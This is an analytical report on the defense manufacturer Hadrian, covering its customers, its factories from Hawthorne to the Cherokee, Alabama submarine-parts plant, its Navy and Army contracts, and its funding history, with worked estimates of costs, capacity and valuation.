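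The Army's Texarkana contract has a fixed price, so Hadrian bears the risk of cost overruns. The Army opened the contract to competition but received only one bid, according to HigherGov, so it had no other offer to compare. The U.S. Army's *Army accelerates advanced manufacturing with contracting award at Red River* (2026) describes what the plant is supposed to do, but the contract runs until March 2027 and its results are not yet known.

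The Navy has arranged to pay its $900 million for the Alabama factory only as the plant demonstrates results, according to 256 Today. If the Navy published the targets for each payment and the dates Hadrian met them, they would be a better test of its performance than anything now public.

Reporting on a possible Pentagon loan in *A Startup Tied to Donald Trump Jr*, Faturechi and Davis (2026) described Hadrian as a contractor with a "largely untested track record". That is a fair description of the public record, though Lockheed and the Navy may have seen much more in private.

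### The figures Hadrian keeps private

Hadrian does not appear to have published the four figures that would answer most of the questions above: audited output, on-time delivery, the share of parts that pass inspection the first time, and profit margins. The missing delivery figure is especially noticeable because the company promises parts in "less time, on time" and has often criticized other shops for late or faulty orders.

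Hadrian has good reasons for some of this secrecy. In 2024, Power declined to name defense customers or describe their parts. A monthly count of one missile component could reveal how many missiles the United States is making, and customers could use Hadrian's margins to bargain for lower prices. Private companies seldom publish their accounts, and most competing shops don't publish delivery records either.

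Confidentiality is a weaker reason to withhold company-wide percentages. Hadrian could publish the share of orders it delivered on time and the share of parts that passed inspection the first time without identifying a customer or a weapon. It could also pay an auditor to check the numbers. Power does not plan to take the company public until 2029 at the earliest, according to The Next Web, so it may be years before securities law requires Hadrian to publish audited accounts. Those accounts would show revenue and margins, but not necessarily how many parts arrived late.

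## What customers buy: parts, production cells and whole factories

A customer can order parts from Hadrian, reserve a group of machines, or have the company build and run an entire factory. Hadrian's *The Future of American Production*, a page on its website, calls these Production On-Demand, Manufacturing-as-a-Service and Factories-as-a-Service. Hadrian does not publish how it prices or sells them, according to Rudansky and colleagues, so some of the account below is inferred from how such deals usually work.

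The main question in any of these deals is who pays for idle machines. Suppose an automated cell costs $2 million and lasts seven years, which works out to about $286,000 a year. The equipment then costs $43 per hour of cutting if it cuts metal 75% of the time, and $109 if it does so only 30% of the time.

### Parts made to order

Hadrian owns the machines in its own plants, and customers pay for finished parts. A satellite company that orders five brackets has no obligation to buy more. If it doesn't order again, Hadrian has to find other work for the machine, which is fairly easy when it can cut another customer's part the next day.

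The three-to-seven-year production contracts that Power described would reduce this risk, but only if they guarantee a minimum quantity. Many long-term supply agreements fix a price and leave the quantity to later orders. Hadrian has not disclosed whether its contracts guarantee a minimum.

### Cells reserved for one customer

Hadrian's second offer is a machining or inspection cell dedicated to one customer, in Hadrian's plant or the customer's. If the cell is in the customer's plant, Hadrian brings its own systems and trained operators.

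The best-known example is the missile-plant cell that Lockheed Martin announced in December 2025. Lockheed wants it to make parts for weapons such as the PAC-3 MSE and THAAD missile interceptors, the Precision Strike Missile (PrSM) and GMLRS guided rockets. Lockheed called the arrangement factory-as-a-service, though it better fits Hadrian's description of the smaller offer.

The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which usually records what two companies intend without obliging either to buy anything. The news site 256 Today reported in March 2026 that Hadrian was already operating a cell inside a Lockheed missile plant. If so, the cell was set up quickly, but the site did not say what it had made.

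Neither company has said who owns the machines. If Hadrian owns them, it probably needs Lockheed to guarantee a minimum payment, because it would struggle to fill idle hours by making parts for Lockheed's competitors inside a Lockheed plant. If Lockheed owns them, Lockheed bears the cost of idle time and pays Hadrian for the software and operators.

### Factories-as-a-service

Hadrian's largest offer, launched in July 2025, covers improvements to a customer's existing factory as well as new production of parts, assemblies or complete products. In Breaking Defense's *Manufacturing startup Hadrian to expand to Arizona* (2025), Power said the demand came mainly from programs that were hard to scale up or very short of workers. He said customers wanted Hadrian to "handle all of the manufacturing".

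Hadrian promises "committed capacity without overhead" to customers who want a dedicated plant. The customer doesn't have to manage a building or a workforce. But someone has to pay for unused capacity, and the customer might do so through a fee, a minimum order or a higher price per part. In February 2024 Power was also considering joint ventures, in which the customer would share the cost.

Hadrian's two public government deals divide the risk differently. In Alabama, Hadrian puts up more than $1.5 billion of private capital first, and the Navy pays as the plant shows results. In Texas, the Army committed about half of the contract's $80 million face value at the outset, according to the Department of War's daily list of awards, *Contracts for March 17, 2026* (2026).

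The Texas contract is the first phase of a project at Red River Army Depot to make components for weapons, including small drones. The U.S. Army planned to spend the next 90 days refining the terms with Hadrian, so the details may have changed. In April the depot was still planning the expansion (Brown, 2026, *Red River highlights advanced manufacturing, OIB capabilities during AMC visit*).

It is not clear what the Army will own at the end. HigherGov's contract-database entry, *W911RQ26CA011*, lists the government's description of the purchase as "Data Rights and Intellectual Property", but the industry code is for industrial machinery. If the Army is buying broad rights to Hadrian's designs and software, it might eventually be able to run the plant without Hadrian. However, these labels are often rough, and they are not enough to determine who will own the machines.

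### Why a single product is easier to automate

In August 2024, Power told Rudansky and colleagues that setting up an autonomous factory for a single product is "100x easier" than making whatever a customer sends. He did not explain the figure, but the brackets show why the difference could be large.

Five brackets need about nine hours of programming, set-up and first-article inspection, or 108 minutes each. A machine that cut only brackets for a year, at ten minutes each and 75% uptime, would make about 39,000. The same nine hours would add less than a second to each one. Even 1,000 hours of engineering work to perfect the process would add only a minute and a half per bracket.

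They could use that time to design a gripper that fits the bracket exactly, or to remove every wasted movement from the program. Nobody would have to interpret a new drawing or work out how to clamp a new shape. With thousands of measurements of the same hole, they could also detect a steady drift that may never show up in an order of five parts. Power said such a line could run "full lights out, 24/7".

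The drawback is that the line depends on one product. If the satellite company redesigns the bracket or loses its own contract, Hadrian can reprogram the machines but may have to scrap the custom grippers and fixtures. A plant that makes many different parts is harder to automate, but Hadrian can more easily replace a lost order there with other work.

A simpler problem is also easier for competitors to solve. Power said Hadrian was "probably the only company in the US" that could build a fully automated line of this kind, which is hard to believe if the job is 100 times easier than Hadrian's usual work. Car makers have run dedicated machining lines for decades, and one of them, General Motors, plans to work with Lockheed on weapons production, according to an Axios headline. Hadrian's experience with constantly changing work should be a bigger advantage for projects like the Lockheed cell,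 which has to make various parts for several weapons.

### Datum Source and Atlas

Hadrian also sells parts that other companies make, through the network of outside shops it acquired with Datum Source in August 2024. Three supply-chain specialists from SpaceX founded Datum, a California startup that also sold software for managing purchases from first request to final payment, according to FinSMEs' *Hadrian Acquires Datum Source*. The acquisition price is not public. Datum had earlier raised $5.6 million at a $30 million valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Autonomous factory firm Hadrian buys Datum Source* (2024).

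Hadrian's purchase of Datum Source brought it about 30 young aerospace and defense companies as customers, Defense Tech Signals reports. Outside shops could make these customers' prototypes, and Hadrian could take over the work if a design reached larger volumes. Hadrian also planned to add its manufacturability and quality software to Datum's platform, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Manufacturing Startup Hadrian Acquires Software Company Datum Source*.

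Hadrian now offers a similar service called Atlas, probably built partly on Datum's. It began testing Atlas with customers in early 2025. For an undisclosed fee or markup, Hadrian handles purchasing from a network of vetted suppliers and can cover every item on a product's parts list.

This is useful because a customer cannot finish a product until the last part arrives. If a drone needs 50 parts from outside shops and each has a 98% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all 50 arrive on time is 36% (0.98⁵⁰, assuming the delays are independent). Atlas could help by spotting late orders and finding substitutes. But Hadrian also becomes responsible for work by outside shops, whose machines Opus does not run. These shops may include some of the small suppliers Power criticizes for late deliveries.

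### 3D printing

Hadrian (2026) announced a 3D printing division, Hadrian Additive, in January. A metal 3D printer typically spreads a thin layer of powder, melts some of it with a laser, and repeats until the part is complete. It can make features that a cutting tool cannot reach, such as curved cooling channels inside a rocket engine, and a printed part can sometimes replace a casting that would take months to arrive.

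Printing fits reasonably well with Hadrian's other work, because printed surfaces are usually too rough for close tolerances and need machining and inspection afterward. But a printer creates the metal as it builds the part and can leave pores or cracks inside, a problem machining mostly avoids because it starts with metal that a mill has already tested. Customers therefore have to approve the printer, the powder and the settings as well as the finished shape.

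Hadrian expected its first 3D printing capacity to start work during 2026, according to Fulco's *Hadrian Launches 3D Printing Division*. At the launch, it gave no details of the machines it would use, according to TCT Magazine's *Hadrian launches additive manufacturing division*. Hadrian will compete with some of its own customers. Lockheed, for example, had added 16,000 square feet of printing space to its plant in Grand Prairie, Texas, by November 2024, according to its *Additive Manufacturing Expansion Helps Meet Demand for Advanced Capabilities* (2024).

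### Named customers

Hadrian keeps most customer names private, but several have become public.

| Customer | What is public | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Rocket Lab, Astra | Hadrian was serving all three | March 2022 | Rudansky and colleagues |
| Anduril | "Strategic partnership" to shorten lead times | June 2023 | Rudansky and colleagues |
| Astranis, Shield AI | Smaller companies that Hadrian could support better after buying Datum | August 2024 | Rudansky and colleagues |
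| Lockheed Martin | Memorandum for a cell in a missile plant | December 2025 | Lockheed Martin |
| U.S. Army | $39.2 million committed, $80 million face value | March 2026 | Department of War |
| U.S. Navy | Submarine parts from the Alabama factory | March 2026 | 256 Today |
| RTX | Works with Hadrian; no contract described | August 2026 | Axios |

The list shows a move from space startups toward large weapons makers and the government, but it gives little information about how much each customer buys. RTX also has a financial interest in Hadrian's success because its venture arm invested in the company in 2023.

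### Replacing an established supplier

Before a prime moves a part to a new supplier, it has to approve the supplier's process, inspect the first pieces and sometimes repeat tests on the finished weapon. Suppose these steps cost $50,000 for one part, and Hadrian passes on the full saving of $37.80 per piece from the earlier cost example. The prime would have to buy about 1,320 pieces to break even. Price alone wouldn't justify switching for a part it orders five at a time.

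A Lockheed executive told Rudansky and colleagues in 2023 that the F-35 fighter's supply chain had been set up 15 years earlier and had mostly stayed the same. New suppliers can join new weapons programs more easily, but few of these programs start each year. Congress also often funds the government through continuing resolutions, temporary measures that prohibit new programs.

Hadrian can sometimes win work without displacing another supplier. When a prime needs more parts than its suppliers can make, it can add Hadrian and keep the others. Lockheed said its cell was meant to increase output. If a supplier closes, the prime has to pay to switch anyway. Once Hadrian is approved to make a part, the same switching costs make it harder for a newcomer to replace it.

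### Customers that build their own plants

SpaceX was so frustrated with its suppliers that it took up to 80% of its production in-house. Anduril is building Arsenal-1, a five-million-square-foot factory in Ohio, and expected to start production there by July 2026. Anduril said the factory would be able to make nearly 90% of the company's products.

Power replied that Arsenal-1 would consist mostly of assembly lines, which need parts from companies like Hadrian. Anduril's description partly supports him, since the company said the factory would use "commercially available components and materials". But a design that relies on commercial components may need fewer custom precision parts, so Arsenal-1 could increase Anduril's output much more than its orders from Hadrian.

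Factories-as-a-service is a better answer because it lets Hadrian earn money from customers that want production in their own facilities, such as the U.S. Army. The Army is making small-drone parts in its own depots, according to its *Army accelerates sweeping transformation across the organic industrial base*, and chose Hadrian to set up the plant at Red River.

Hadrian may have been the only bidder at Red River, but it has competition for this work too. In August 2026 the Army gave Siemens Government Technologies a similar $80 million contract to modernize a plant for drone-motor parts at Anniston Army Depot (Jamison, 2026, *Army Taps SGT for $80M UAS Parts Facility Modernization Deal*).

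### Online marketplaces

A company that needs a few parts can also upload its designs to a marketplace, which finds a shop to make them. Xometry claims a network of 10,000 manufacturers. Its revenue was $604 million in the 12 months before Rudansky and colleagues' October 2025 profile, about 20 times what Hadrian expected for 2024. Proto Labs, which specializes in prototypes and short runs, took in $509 million.

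Critics usually object that marketplaces have little control over quality and delivery because independent shops do the work. Such control matters more for a missile than for a prototype robot. Atlas has the same weakness, so Hadrian's advantage is in the parts it makes itself. Marketplaces mostly compete for the small, changeable orders that Hadrian finds least attractive, and they are probably a less serious threat than customers' own factories.

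### Demand after the wars

Wars in Eastern Europe and the Middle East have increased demand for missiles, and orders could fall when the fighting ends. Power told Axios that the United States needs mass production in place for "the next four to 10 years". If he is right, a cell that lasts seven years could wear out while demand is still high, or have up to three years of use left when demand falls.

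In July 2026 the Army replaced a one-year arrangement for PAC-3 MSE interceptors with a seven-year one, raising the maximum value by $53.9 billion to $58.6 billion (Ames, 2026, *U.S. Army Awards replacing a 1-Year Undefinitized Contract Action*). The new ceiling averages $8.4 billion a year, compared with about $4.8 billion under the old arrangement. This larger, longer commitment gives Lockheed's suppliers a much better reason to invest in machines.

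The ceiling is not guaranteed, though. The Army committed no money when it awarded the contract, and the two sides had yet to settle the final terms. The contract is also with Lockheed, which has not said how much of the work, if any, will go to Hadrian.

Power has named semiconductors and energy as other industries Hadrian could serve. Hadrian's general-purpose plants could take on this work gradually, as they already do with new aerospace parts. But a line built for one missile would first need new fixtures and programs, and a customer would have to approve them.

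## The factories built so far, from Hawthorne to Alabama

Hadrian's first factories made parts for many customers. Its newest, in Cherokee, Alabama, will make parts only for Navy submarines once production starts. It has more than three times the floor space of all the others combined.

| Plant | Square feet | Cost | Planned jobs | Purpose | Opened | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory 1, Hawthorne | 20,000 | Not public | Not public | Research and first orders | By late 2021 | No longer on Hadrian's list |
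| Factory 2, Torrance | 100,000 | Not public | Not public | Parts for many customers | 2022 | Operating |
| Factory X, Torrance | About 210,000 (inferred) | Not public | Not public | Research | 2025 | Operating |
| Factory 3, Mesa | 270,000–290,000 | $200 million | 350 | Parts on a larger scale | January 2026 | Operating, output not public |
| Factory 4, Cherokee | 2.2 million | $360 million for the production facility | 900–1,000 | Submarine parts | March 2026 | Hiring and fitting out, no reported deliveries |

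### Hawthorne and Torrance

Factory 1 was a research site that could also fill orders. It had "cracked floors and linoleum everywhere", according to Rudansky and colleagues. Orders soon outgrew it, and Hadrian began building Factory 2 in November 2021. The Hadrian website now leaves Factory 1 off its list of plants, so the company has probably moved out.

Factory 2 was the first plant Hadrian designed from the ground up, and the company dates it to 2022. If it filled up around the end of 2024, as Power expected, it took at least two years to reach full use after opening, and larger plants may also take years to fill.

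Factory X develops new manufacturing methods for the other plants. Hadrian does not seem to have published its size, but it can be estimated from the company's January 2026 figure of about 600,000 square feet for its two Torrance sites and Mesa combined. Subtracting 100,000 for Factory 2 and 290,000 for Mesa leaves about 210,000 for Factory X. In July 2025 Hadrian said it was looking for a 400,000-square-foot headquarters and research center and would have it running by January. Factory X is about half that size, so either the company settled for less space or the larger site is still to come.

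### Mesa

Factory 3 is in an industrial park near Mesa Gateway Airport, outside Phoenix. Hadrian took 269,500 square feet, according to The Real Deal's *AI-powered defense manufacturer drops $200M to set up factory in Mesa* (2025), which early reports rounded to 270,000. By the opening, the company gave the factory's size as 290,000 square feet. It has not explained the difference, which could just be added office space.

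The Mesa plant opened close to schedule. In August 2024, before Hadrian had chosen a state, Power predicted that the plant would come online in late 2025. The company announced the site on July 17, 2025, promised full operation by January, and cut the ribbon on January 29, 2026. Six and a half months from announcement to opening is slightly longer than the "under six months" Hadrian advertises for a new factory. It is still fast, although a developer supplied the building.

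It is much less clear what the Mesa factory makes. Arizona Commerce Authority's *Hadrian Celebrates Ribbon Cutting Of Factory 3 Facility In Mesa* (2026) described the plant as "already in production" of precision components for aerospace and defense. Edelen noted in the Phoenix Business Journal's *Defense contractor opens huge East Valley factory* that local incentives would help fill some of the 350 jobs. Neither source named a part, a customer or a quantity, and no later report seems to have done so.

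In 2026, Hadrian sought a quality specialist in Arizona who would prepare shipment documents, so its Mesa factory was probably shipping parts or about to. It is not known whether the factory was shipping hundreds of parts a month or tens of thousands, or how many people worked there.

Hadrian planned for the Mesa factory to have four times the throughput of the Torrance factory with 2.7 to 2.9 times the floor space, so each square foot would have to produce about 40% to 50% more. Hadrian could do that by packing machines more tightly, running them for more hours or choosing parts that take less time to cut.

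### The old railcar plant

Factory 4 occupies a mile-long building in the Barton Riverfront Industrial Park, in the Shoals area of northwest Alabama. FreightCar America built railcars there until 2021, when it moved production to Mexico. In January 2024, AE Industrial Partners, a Florida investment firm, announced that an affiliate had bought the empty plant and hoped to attract aerospace companies (Delinski, 2026, *Hadrian, Navy partnering on project*). The affiliate may still own the building, because at the opening the local congressman, Robert Aderholt, thanked "AE Shoals" for providing it.

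The site suits heavy work because it has room for very large parts, power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, and the Tennessee River nearby. Local officials are trying to build a river port for the project, according to the Franklin County Times' *Hadrian plant is ‘game changer’ for Alabama* (2026). Some submarine assemblies are much easier to move by barge than by road.

The plant could matter a great deal to Cherokee, a town of about 1,000 residents that lost its only grocery store in 2024. Many residents drive to Decatur or Huntsville for work. Officials' job forecasts vary. Senator Tommy Tuberville gave a range of 750 to 1,500, while the local economic development authority gave the most precise estimate, 888 jobs at an average of $35.24 an hour. That is about $73,000 a year, so the "more than $70,000" in other reports is probably this average, which would include engineers and managers.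 A new technician might earn much less.

### Submarine parts and shipyard hours

Hadrian will make parts for Virginia-class attack submarines and Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear ballistic missiles. It has not named the parts, but Hadrian (2026) describes them as the components, assemblies and finished products that the industry thinks have the most effect on submarine schedules. The work includes welding, fabrication, assembly and testing as well as machining.

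The Navy wants this plant because its shipyards cannot find enough workers. Vice Admiral Robert Gaucher, who is in charge of submarine production, called the shortage "a math problem", according to Defense One. A basic Virginia-class submarine takes about 13 million hours of labor, a version with extra payload space takes 18 million, and a Columbia takes 34 million. The Navy wants two Virginias and one Columbia a year. If both Virginias are the larger version, the total is:

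2 × 18 million + 34 million = 70 million hours

A thousand people working 2,000 hours a year would supply 2 million hours, or about 3% of that. If machines did 80% of the work, as Hadrian intends, each hour of human labor would accomplish what used to take five, and the plant could replace 10 million hours, or 14% of the total. Power said the factory should be "five to 10 times more productive". Five times matches the 80% goal, but ten times would require automating 90% of the work.

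Even 10 million hours may overstate the labor the shipyards would save, because they may already buy some of the parts from outside suppliers. It is also unclear whether Gaucher's totals include suppliers' hours.

Gaucher also wants parts to arrive just before the yards need them. A valve that arrives six months late can hold up a whole section of the submarine, even if making the valve takes a tiny fraction of the labor. A plant that reliably delivered a few dozen of the worst bottleneck parts could therefore speed up construction more than would be expected from its share of the labor hours.

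The Navy calls this approach distributed shipbuilding. Factories far from the coast make components so the yards in Connecticut, Rhode Island and Virginia can concentrate on the submarine's large modules. The Navy has spent roughly $9.8 billion since 2018 on the submarine industrial base, including suppliers, according to a Congressional Research Service figure cited by Defense One, but production is still behind schedule.

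### Promised dates and progress by November

The plant was not yet in production at its ribbon-cutting on March 20, 2026. Hadrian CEO Chris Power expected it to deliver its first material within a year and reach full capacity within two. The U.S. Navy's *Advanced Shipbuilding 'Factory of the Future' Opens in Alabama* (2026) gives a timeline of 18 to 24 months from the start of the project to full-rate production. In that time Hadrian has to install the equipment, prove that its parts are acceptable, satisfy the SUBSAFE safety program, and make a small first run.

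In its announcement, Hadrian applies the two-year target only to the first phase of the plant, with other parts of the site still to be built.

Everett (2026), in *Hadrian starts hiring at the Shoals submarine plant*, reported on September 8 that Hadrian was starting its first round of hiring, six months after the opening, with jobs for upper management and engineers. The company aimed to employ over 100 people by the end of the year and 900 by the end of 2029. It was still building the production facility.

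At the plant on November 18, Hadrian announced a three-year partnership with the University of Alabama and Auburn University that will bring students onto the factory floor from 2027. Blevins (2026) covered the announcement in the latest local report, *Hadrian partners with Alabama, Auburn on 3-year Iron Bowl initiative*, but did not mention any parts made at or shipped from the plant.

So by late November Cherokee was most likely making no submarine parts, or at most trial pieces. Hadrian had not missed its deadline, since a first delivery by March 2027 would still meet it. A small batch by then seems possible, particularly if Torrance or Mesa does some of the machining, but it would be little evidence of whether the plant can mass-produce anything.

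The hiring plan raises more doubt about the later date. Full-rate production is due by about March 2028, but Hadrian doesn't expect to have 900 workers until 21 months after that. The first phase may need only a few hundred people, but if it needs most of the 900, the schedule has already slipped.

### What the Navy agreed to

At the opening, John Phelan, then Secretary of the Navy, called the agreement a "novel transaction". Private investors put in more than $1.5 billion first, and the Navy follows with $900 million, which depends on demonstrated performance. Phelan contrasted this with "free money" for contractors and promised "downside protection and upside participation", according to the U.S. Navy.

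As a hypothetical example of how the downside protection could work, suppose the Navy pays $300 million when the plant is equipped, $300 million when its parts pass qualification, and $300 million when the plant reaches full production rate. If Hadrian equips the plant but never qualifies a part, the Navy loses $300 million and private investors lose far more. Under a traditional cost-plus contract, the government would reimburse Hadrian's allowable costs and add a fee, even if the project went badly.

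The Navy has not published the actual milestones. Defense One reports that the contract supports "non-recurring engineering", which means one-time work such as designing a production process, making special tooling and qualifying the first parts. A payment for finishing that work would be weaker evidence of success than a payment for delivering a thousand valves. It is also unclear whether all of the private money must be spent before the Navy pays anything.

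Phelan said the Navy "has a stake in the outcome" but did not say whether that meant shares in Hadrian, a portion of the plant's profits or lower prices on parts.

The agreement also exposes the Navy to delay. If the plant fails in 2028, the Navy may keep most of its $900 million, but it will have lost two years in which it could have built up another supplier. Hadrian took a clear risk too, because by the opening it had raised $625 million in total, according to 256 Today, well short of the $1.5 billion. Its much larger funding round came five months later.

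The Navy has since made a similar deal with Anduril. In October 2026 the two announced Arsenal-2, a shipyard of more than two million square feet in Baltimore County, Maryland, that will also make large parts for Virginia-class submarines. Anduril is to invest $3.7 billion, and the Navy will pay up to $2.9 billion for demonstrated production, according to MarineLink's *US Navy, Anduril Unveil $6.6B Shipyard Plan for Submarine Parts Production* (2026). The Navy's share of the total is up to 44%, compared with 37.5% in its deal with Hadrian. Anduril has to build its site from scratch and doesn't expect to begin operating until 2030, so Hadrian has a head start of perhaps two or three years.

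### One plant or three

Reports differ on what the $2.4 billion covers. 256 Today calls Cherokee a $2.4 billion factory, and Everett attributes the full amount to that one building. Hadrian is partly responsible, because the subtitle of its March press release also refers to a "$2.4 billion public-private facility".

The $2.4 billion almost certainly covers three plants. The same release describes Factory 4 as one of three facilities for the maritime industry and puts combined public and private funding under the Navy contract at $2.4 billion. Defense One describes a $2.4 billion plan for three facilities and quotes the contract's purpose as engineering "across three facilities". Defense Daily's *Hadrian Launches AI-Powered Maritime Industrial Base Factory, Starts with Sub Focus* also reports that the partnership will produce three factories. The Navy's announcement is ambiguous because it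 calls Cherokee the first of three but doesn't break down the funding by plant.

The Franklin County Times and Everett both put the cost of the Cherokee production facility at $360 million, which is 15% of $2.4 billion. The other $2 billion or so would have to pay for two more plants, later phases at Cherokee and the one-time engineering. Hadrian has not published a breakdown.

Hadrian spent about $700 per square foot in Mesa. At that rate, the $360 million would equip only about 500,000 square feet, less than a quarter of the Cherokee building. The comparison is loose because submarine work needs larger machines and heavier cranes than satellite brackets do, but it fits with a first phase that leaves most of the building for later.

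### The foundry and the third plant

One of the other two plants is to be a "Foundry of the Future" for castings and forgings. A foundry makes a casting by pouring molten metal into a mold, while a forge presses or hammers hot metal into shape. Many large submarine parts are cast or forged first, and a machine shop then cuts the surfaces that have to be accurate. Machining can't start until the casting arrives, so even very fast machining can't make up for a casting that is a year late.

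A foundry would therefore remove a bottleneck that Hadrian's existing plants cannot address, but it would also be the company's biggest departure from the work it knows. Hadrian's data on tool wear and toolpaths would do little to prevent the hidden cavities that can form as a casting cools. The company might hire experienced foundry engineers and simplify their work, as it did with machinists, but it would have to learn the process from scratch.

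Company officials told reporters in March that the two remaining facilities would focus on castings, forgings and "other critical materials", and that details would follow in the coming months. Neither appears to have had a publicly known site by late November. Phelan acknowledged talks about putting more Hadrian facilities in the Barton park but did not commit to any.

Power already wants more factories, and told reporters that the Navy's plans would require "five of these big ones". He also suggested that Cherokee might later make drones and munitions. In July 2025 Hadrian said it would announce and scale four or five more facilities within a year. It announced four, if the Army plant in Texas is counted along with Cherokee, the foundry and the third Navy plant. Of these, only Cherokee had opened, and it was not yet making parts at scale.

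### What it takes to copy a factory

Hadrian's plans depend on building the same factory again and again. Power compares this to Amazon adding data centers. The machines, fixtures, software and training should be the same, so that a program written in Torrance works in Mesa and a technician can move between the two.

Hadrian can easily order the same machines and install the same software at a new plant, but someone still has to measure each machine's small errors. The plant also needs trained staff and nearby companies that can apply coatings. Customers may have to approve a part again, because moving its production to another site normally requires a new first-article inspection.

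In February 2024, Power predicted that Factory 2 would eventually run perfectly, and that Hadrian would then copy it and find that "30% of what was working no longer works". He said the cause would be people in the old factory doing things by hand, without anyone noticing, that the software should have done. He expected it to take three months to fix the problems.

Suppose a technician in Torrance always wipes one corner of a pallet because coolant collects and dries there. The step isn't in the procedure, and the technician may never have mentioned it. At the new plant, nobody wipes the corner. A crust builds up, the block sits 0.03 mm too high on one side, and the machine cuts a tilted pocket, even though the software and machine are working correctly and the new technician has followed the procedure.

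Nobody outside Hadrian can tell whether Power's forecast proved correct at Mesa. The company opened the plant nearly on time, which shows that it can equip a new building quickly, but the forecast was about what happens after that. If the three months began at the ribbon-cutting, they ended in late April 2026, and Hadrian has not said how many procedures failed or how long the repairs took. The plant could have been "already in production" in January whether 30% of its processes were failing or 5%.

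The most useful evidence would be a comparison of the same part made in Torrance and Mesa. If 95% of Torrance's brackets pass the first time, Hadrian could publish the share that passed in Mesa's first and sixth months. The second copy of the factory should also go better than the first, because engineers can add any hidden step they find in Mesa to the software for every later plant. If each new site still loses 30%, the company is solving local problems without improving its product.

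Defense Tech Signals warns that if each factory needs heavy custom engineering, investors could value Hadrian as an ordinary capital-intensive manufacturer instead of a software company.

Hadrian has not yet built the same factory twice. Mesa was meant to reproduce the Torrance plant but was nearly three times as large. Cherokee is about eight times the size of Mesa and adds welding, fabrication and assembly to a system developed around machining, so it will be a poor test of whether Hadrian can copy its factories.

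### Floor area and output

The Cherokee plant expanded Hadrian's floor space from about 600,000 square feet to 2.8 million, or 4.7 times the earlier total. Hadrian gives the new total as 2.85 million. The new building alone is 3.7 times the size of the three earlier plants combined, not "roughly seven times", as 256 Today wrote.

A factory's output depends on how many machines it has, how long they run and what they make, so output did not grow 4.7 times on the day of the ribbon-cutting. Staffing gives some idea of how empty Cherokee is. Mesa's plan allows about 800 square feet for each of its 350 jobs. Cherokee would have about 2,200 square feet per person with 1,000 workers, but 22,000 with the 100 Hadrian hoped to employ there by the end of 2026.

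Output per square foot also depends on the type of work. A machine that cuts satellite brackets might fit in a garage-sized space and finish several an hour. A submarine assembly could occupy ten times that space for weeks while people and robots weld, machine and test it. Even when full, the Cherokee factory might therefore make far fewer pieces than the one in Mesa, though they could still be worth more.

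Some of the equipment may also stand idle on purpose. Power told reporters that the Navy needs factories "hot and ready to go" for orders nobody can plan for, and that automation lets Hadrian keep spare machines without hiring and firing people. Spare capacity makes sense for a military supplier because a submarine in for repair may suddenly need a part that nobody has made for years. But idle machines conflict with the high uptime that makes Hadrian's parts cheap. Neither Hadrian nor the Navy has said who will pay for them.

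## How the company raised its money

Hadrian pays for its factories by selling shares and borrowing money. Its total funding reached about $2 billion in August 2026, according to TechFinitive's *Hadrian raises $1.37bn to accelerate automated US factories*, and more than two-thirds of that came from a single share sale that month.

| Date | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation | Equity or debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
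| Spring 2021 (seed) | $9.5 million | Founders Fund, Lux Capital | Not public | Probably all equity |
| March 2022 (Series A) | $90 million | Lux Capital, a16z | Not public | Probably all equity |
| December 2023, announced February 2024 (Series B) | $117 million | Construct Capital | About $500 million (estimate) | Both, split not public |
| July 2025 (Series C) | $260 million | Founders Fund, Lux Capital | Not public | Probably $110 million equity, $150 million loan |
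| January 2026 | Not announced, perhaps $149 million | Accounts advised by T. Rowe Price | $1.6 billion | Probably all equity |
| August 6, 2026 (Series D) | $1.37 billion | JPMorganChase (anchor), WCM, Washington Harbour, Valor, 137 Ventures, Baillie Gifford | $7.87 billion | All equity |
| August 14, 2026 | Up to $360 million | Morgan Stanley (lead arranger) | None set | All debt |

Most of the details up to 2025 come from Rudansky and colleagues. The seed amount comes from ZoomInfo's *How Much Did Hadrian Raise?*, an entry in a business database.

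### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for the end of 2025 differ by as much as $146 million, and much of the confusion comes from the July 2025 round. The $260 million of Series C financing that Hadrian announced appears to include a factory loan arranged by Morgan Stanley, although the announcement's wording suggests the loan was additional. Rudansky and colleagues report $110 million of equity and a $150 million loan, which add up to $260 million. Washington Technology's *Hadrian secures $260M in Series C capital* (2025) also describes the loan as part of the arrangement. If so, Hadrian borrowed 58% of the $260 million.

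Rudansky and colleagues put the total at $476.5 million in October 2025, the sum of the first four rows of the table, including the Morgan Stanley loan. ZoomInfo's total is $622.5 million because it adds $36 million from unnamed investors in 2021 and lists the $110 million of equity separately from the $260 million, apparently counting it twice. SiliconANGLE's *Hadrian gets $260M in funding to accelerate defense industry manufacturing automation* (2025) gives "more than $500 million". Adding either the unexplained $36 million or a $25 million equipment loan that Rudansky and colleagues mention would bring the $476.5 million above $500 million.

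Hadrian (2026) did not say how much it raised in January. Fundbat, an online database, lists $131 million in December 2025 and $18 million in January 2026, or $149 million together. Adding that to $476.5 million gives $625.5 million, which matches the $625 million that 256 Today reported in March. Fundbat and 256 Today may have used the same source, so the match is only weak confirmation.

The August share sale brings Hadrian's total to just under $2 billion, including the Morgan Stanley loan. About $1.85 billion of that came from selling shares, though the exact figure is slightly lower because Series B included an unknown amount of debt.

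Companies differ in whether they include credit lines in the announced size of a funding round. The missile maker Castelion announced a $1 billion round in the same month that combined $800 million in equity with a $250 million credit line, according to Orrick's *Castelion Raises $1B Series C to Scale Production of Low-Cost Hypersonic Weapons* (2026). By that method, Hadrian's August round would have been $1.73 billion.

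### How the August round worked

Hadrian raised $1.37 billion by selling new shares. Axios reported that the $7.87 billion valuation is post-money, meaning it includes the new cash. The investors therefore valued the company at $6.5 billion before the investment, and their new shares make up 17.4% of the company (1.37 ÷ 7.87).

Some of the buyers already owned part of Hadrian. WCM, one of the co-leads, had invested in Series B, and Founders Fund, Lux Capital and a16z also took part. An earlier investor who held 10% and bought nothing in August would now hold 8.3%, worth $650 million. The original 10% was worth $160 million at January's valuation.

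The Next Web described the rise in Hadrian's valuation as "almost fivefold" in seven months, which is slightly misleading. The valuation rose 4.9 times, from $1.6 billion to $7.87 billion, but part of the increase is the cash that the new investors paid in. The share price rose only about fourfold ($6.5 billion ÷ $1.6 billion), assuming that January's valuation was also post-money and that Hadrian issued few other shares in between.

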